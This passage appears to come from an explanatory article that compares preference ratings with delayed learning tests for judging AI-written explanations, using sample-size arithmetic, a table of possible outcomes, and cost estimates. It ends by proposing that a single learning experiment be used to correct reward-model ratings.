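learners per half = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

That makes about 780 learners in all, or 98 for each version. If the two halves scored the same, the margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations either way, enough to rule out a larger benefit or harm. Adjusting for pretest scores could reduce the number needed to about 250 learners per half, if the pretest and final test have a correlation of 0.6.

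The experiment would be much less sensitive to combinations of features. If an analogy helped 0.2 standard deviations more in a warm explanation than in a neutral one, detecting that difference would take four times as many learners, or more than 3,000.

For each feature, the results could fall into one of these patterns:

| Raters' choices | Delayed test scores | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the feature | Higher with it | Raters are right to favour it, though perhaps too strongly |
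| Favour the feature | About the same | Raters reward decoration |
| Favour the feature | Lower with it | Raters reward something that harms learning |
| Don't favour the feature | Higher with it | Raters undervalue it |

### Why developers still use ratings

Detecting that raters choose one version 55% of the time instead of 50% takes about as many comparisons as the experiment takes learners:

comparisons = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

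The two effects are also similar in size. If the better version raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a random reader of it would outscore a random reader of the other version about 56% of the time.

Measuring learning takes much more paid time than collecting ratings. If a comparison takes two minutes, 780 comparisons take 26 hours, which a group of annotators could finish in a day. Suppose each learner needs 25 minutes for the first session and 15 for the delayed test, and one in five doesn't come back. Researchers would have to recruit about 980 learners and pay for roughly 600 hours, which is 23 times as much. They would also have to wait a week for the delayed test. The calculation slightly underestimates the time ratings need, because choices by the same person or about the same text aren't fully independent.

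An annotator can also read both explanations and compare them directly. A learner who has read one can't forget it before reading the other, so researchers have to compare different people, whose knowledge and ability vary far more than the explanations do. Training also constantly produces new answers, which a reward model can score in seconds. By the time a delayed test produced a result, the language model would have changed.

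Developers could use the expensive learning tests to correct the cheaper ratings instead of replacing them. If raters preferred the warmer explanation in 55% of comparisons but warmth added nothing to test scores, developers could subtract its advantage from the reward, using the kind of penalty Shapira and colleagues worked out. They could then use a single experiment with about 780 learners to correct hundreds of thousands of ratings, at least for the features, subjects and kinds of reader it covered.
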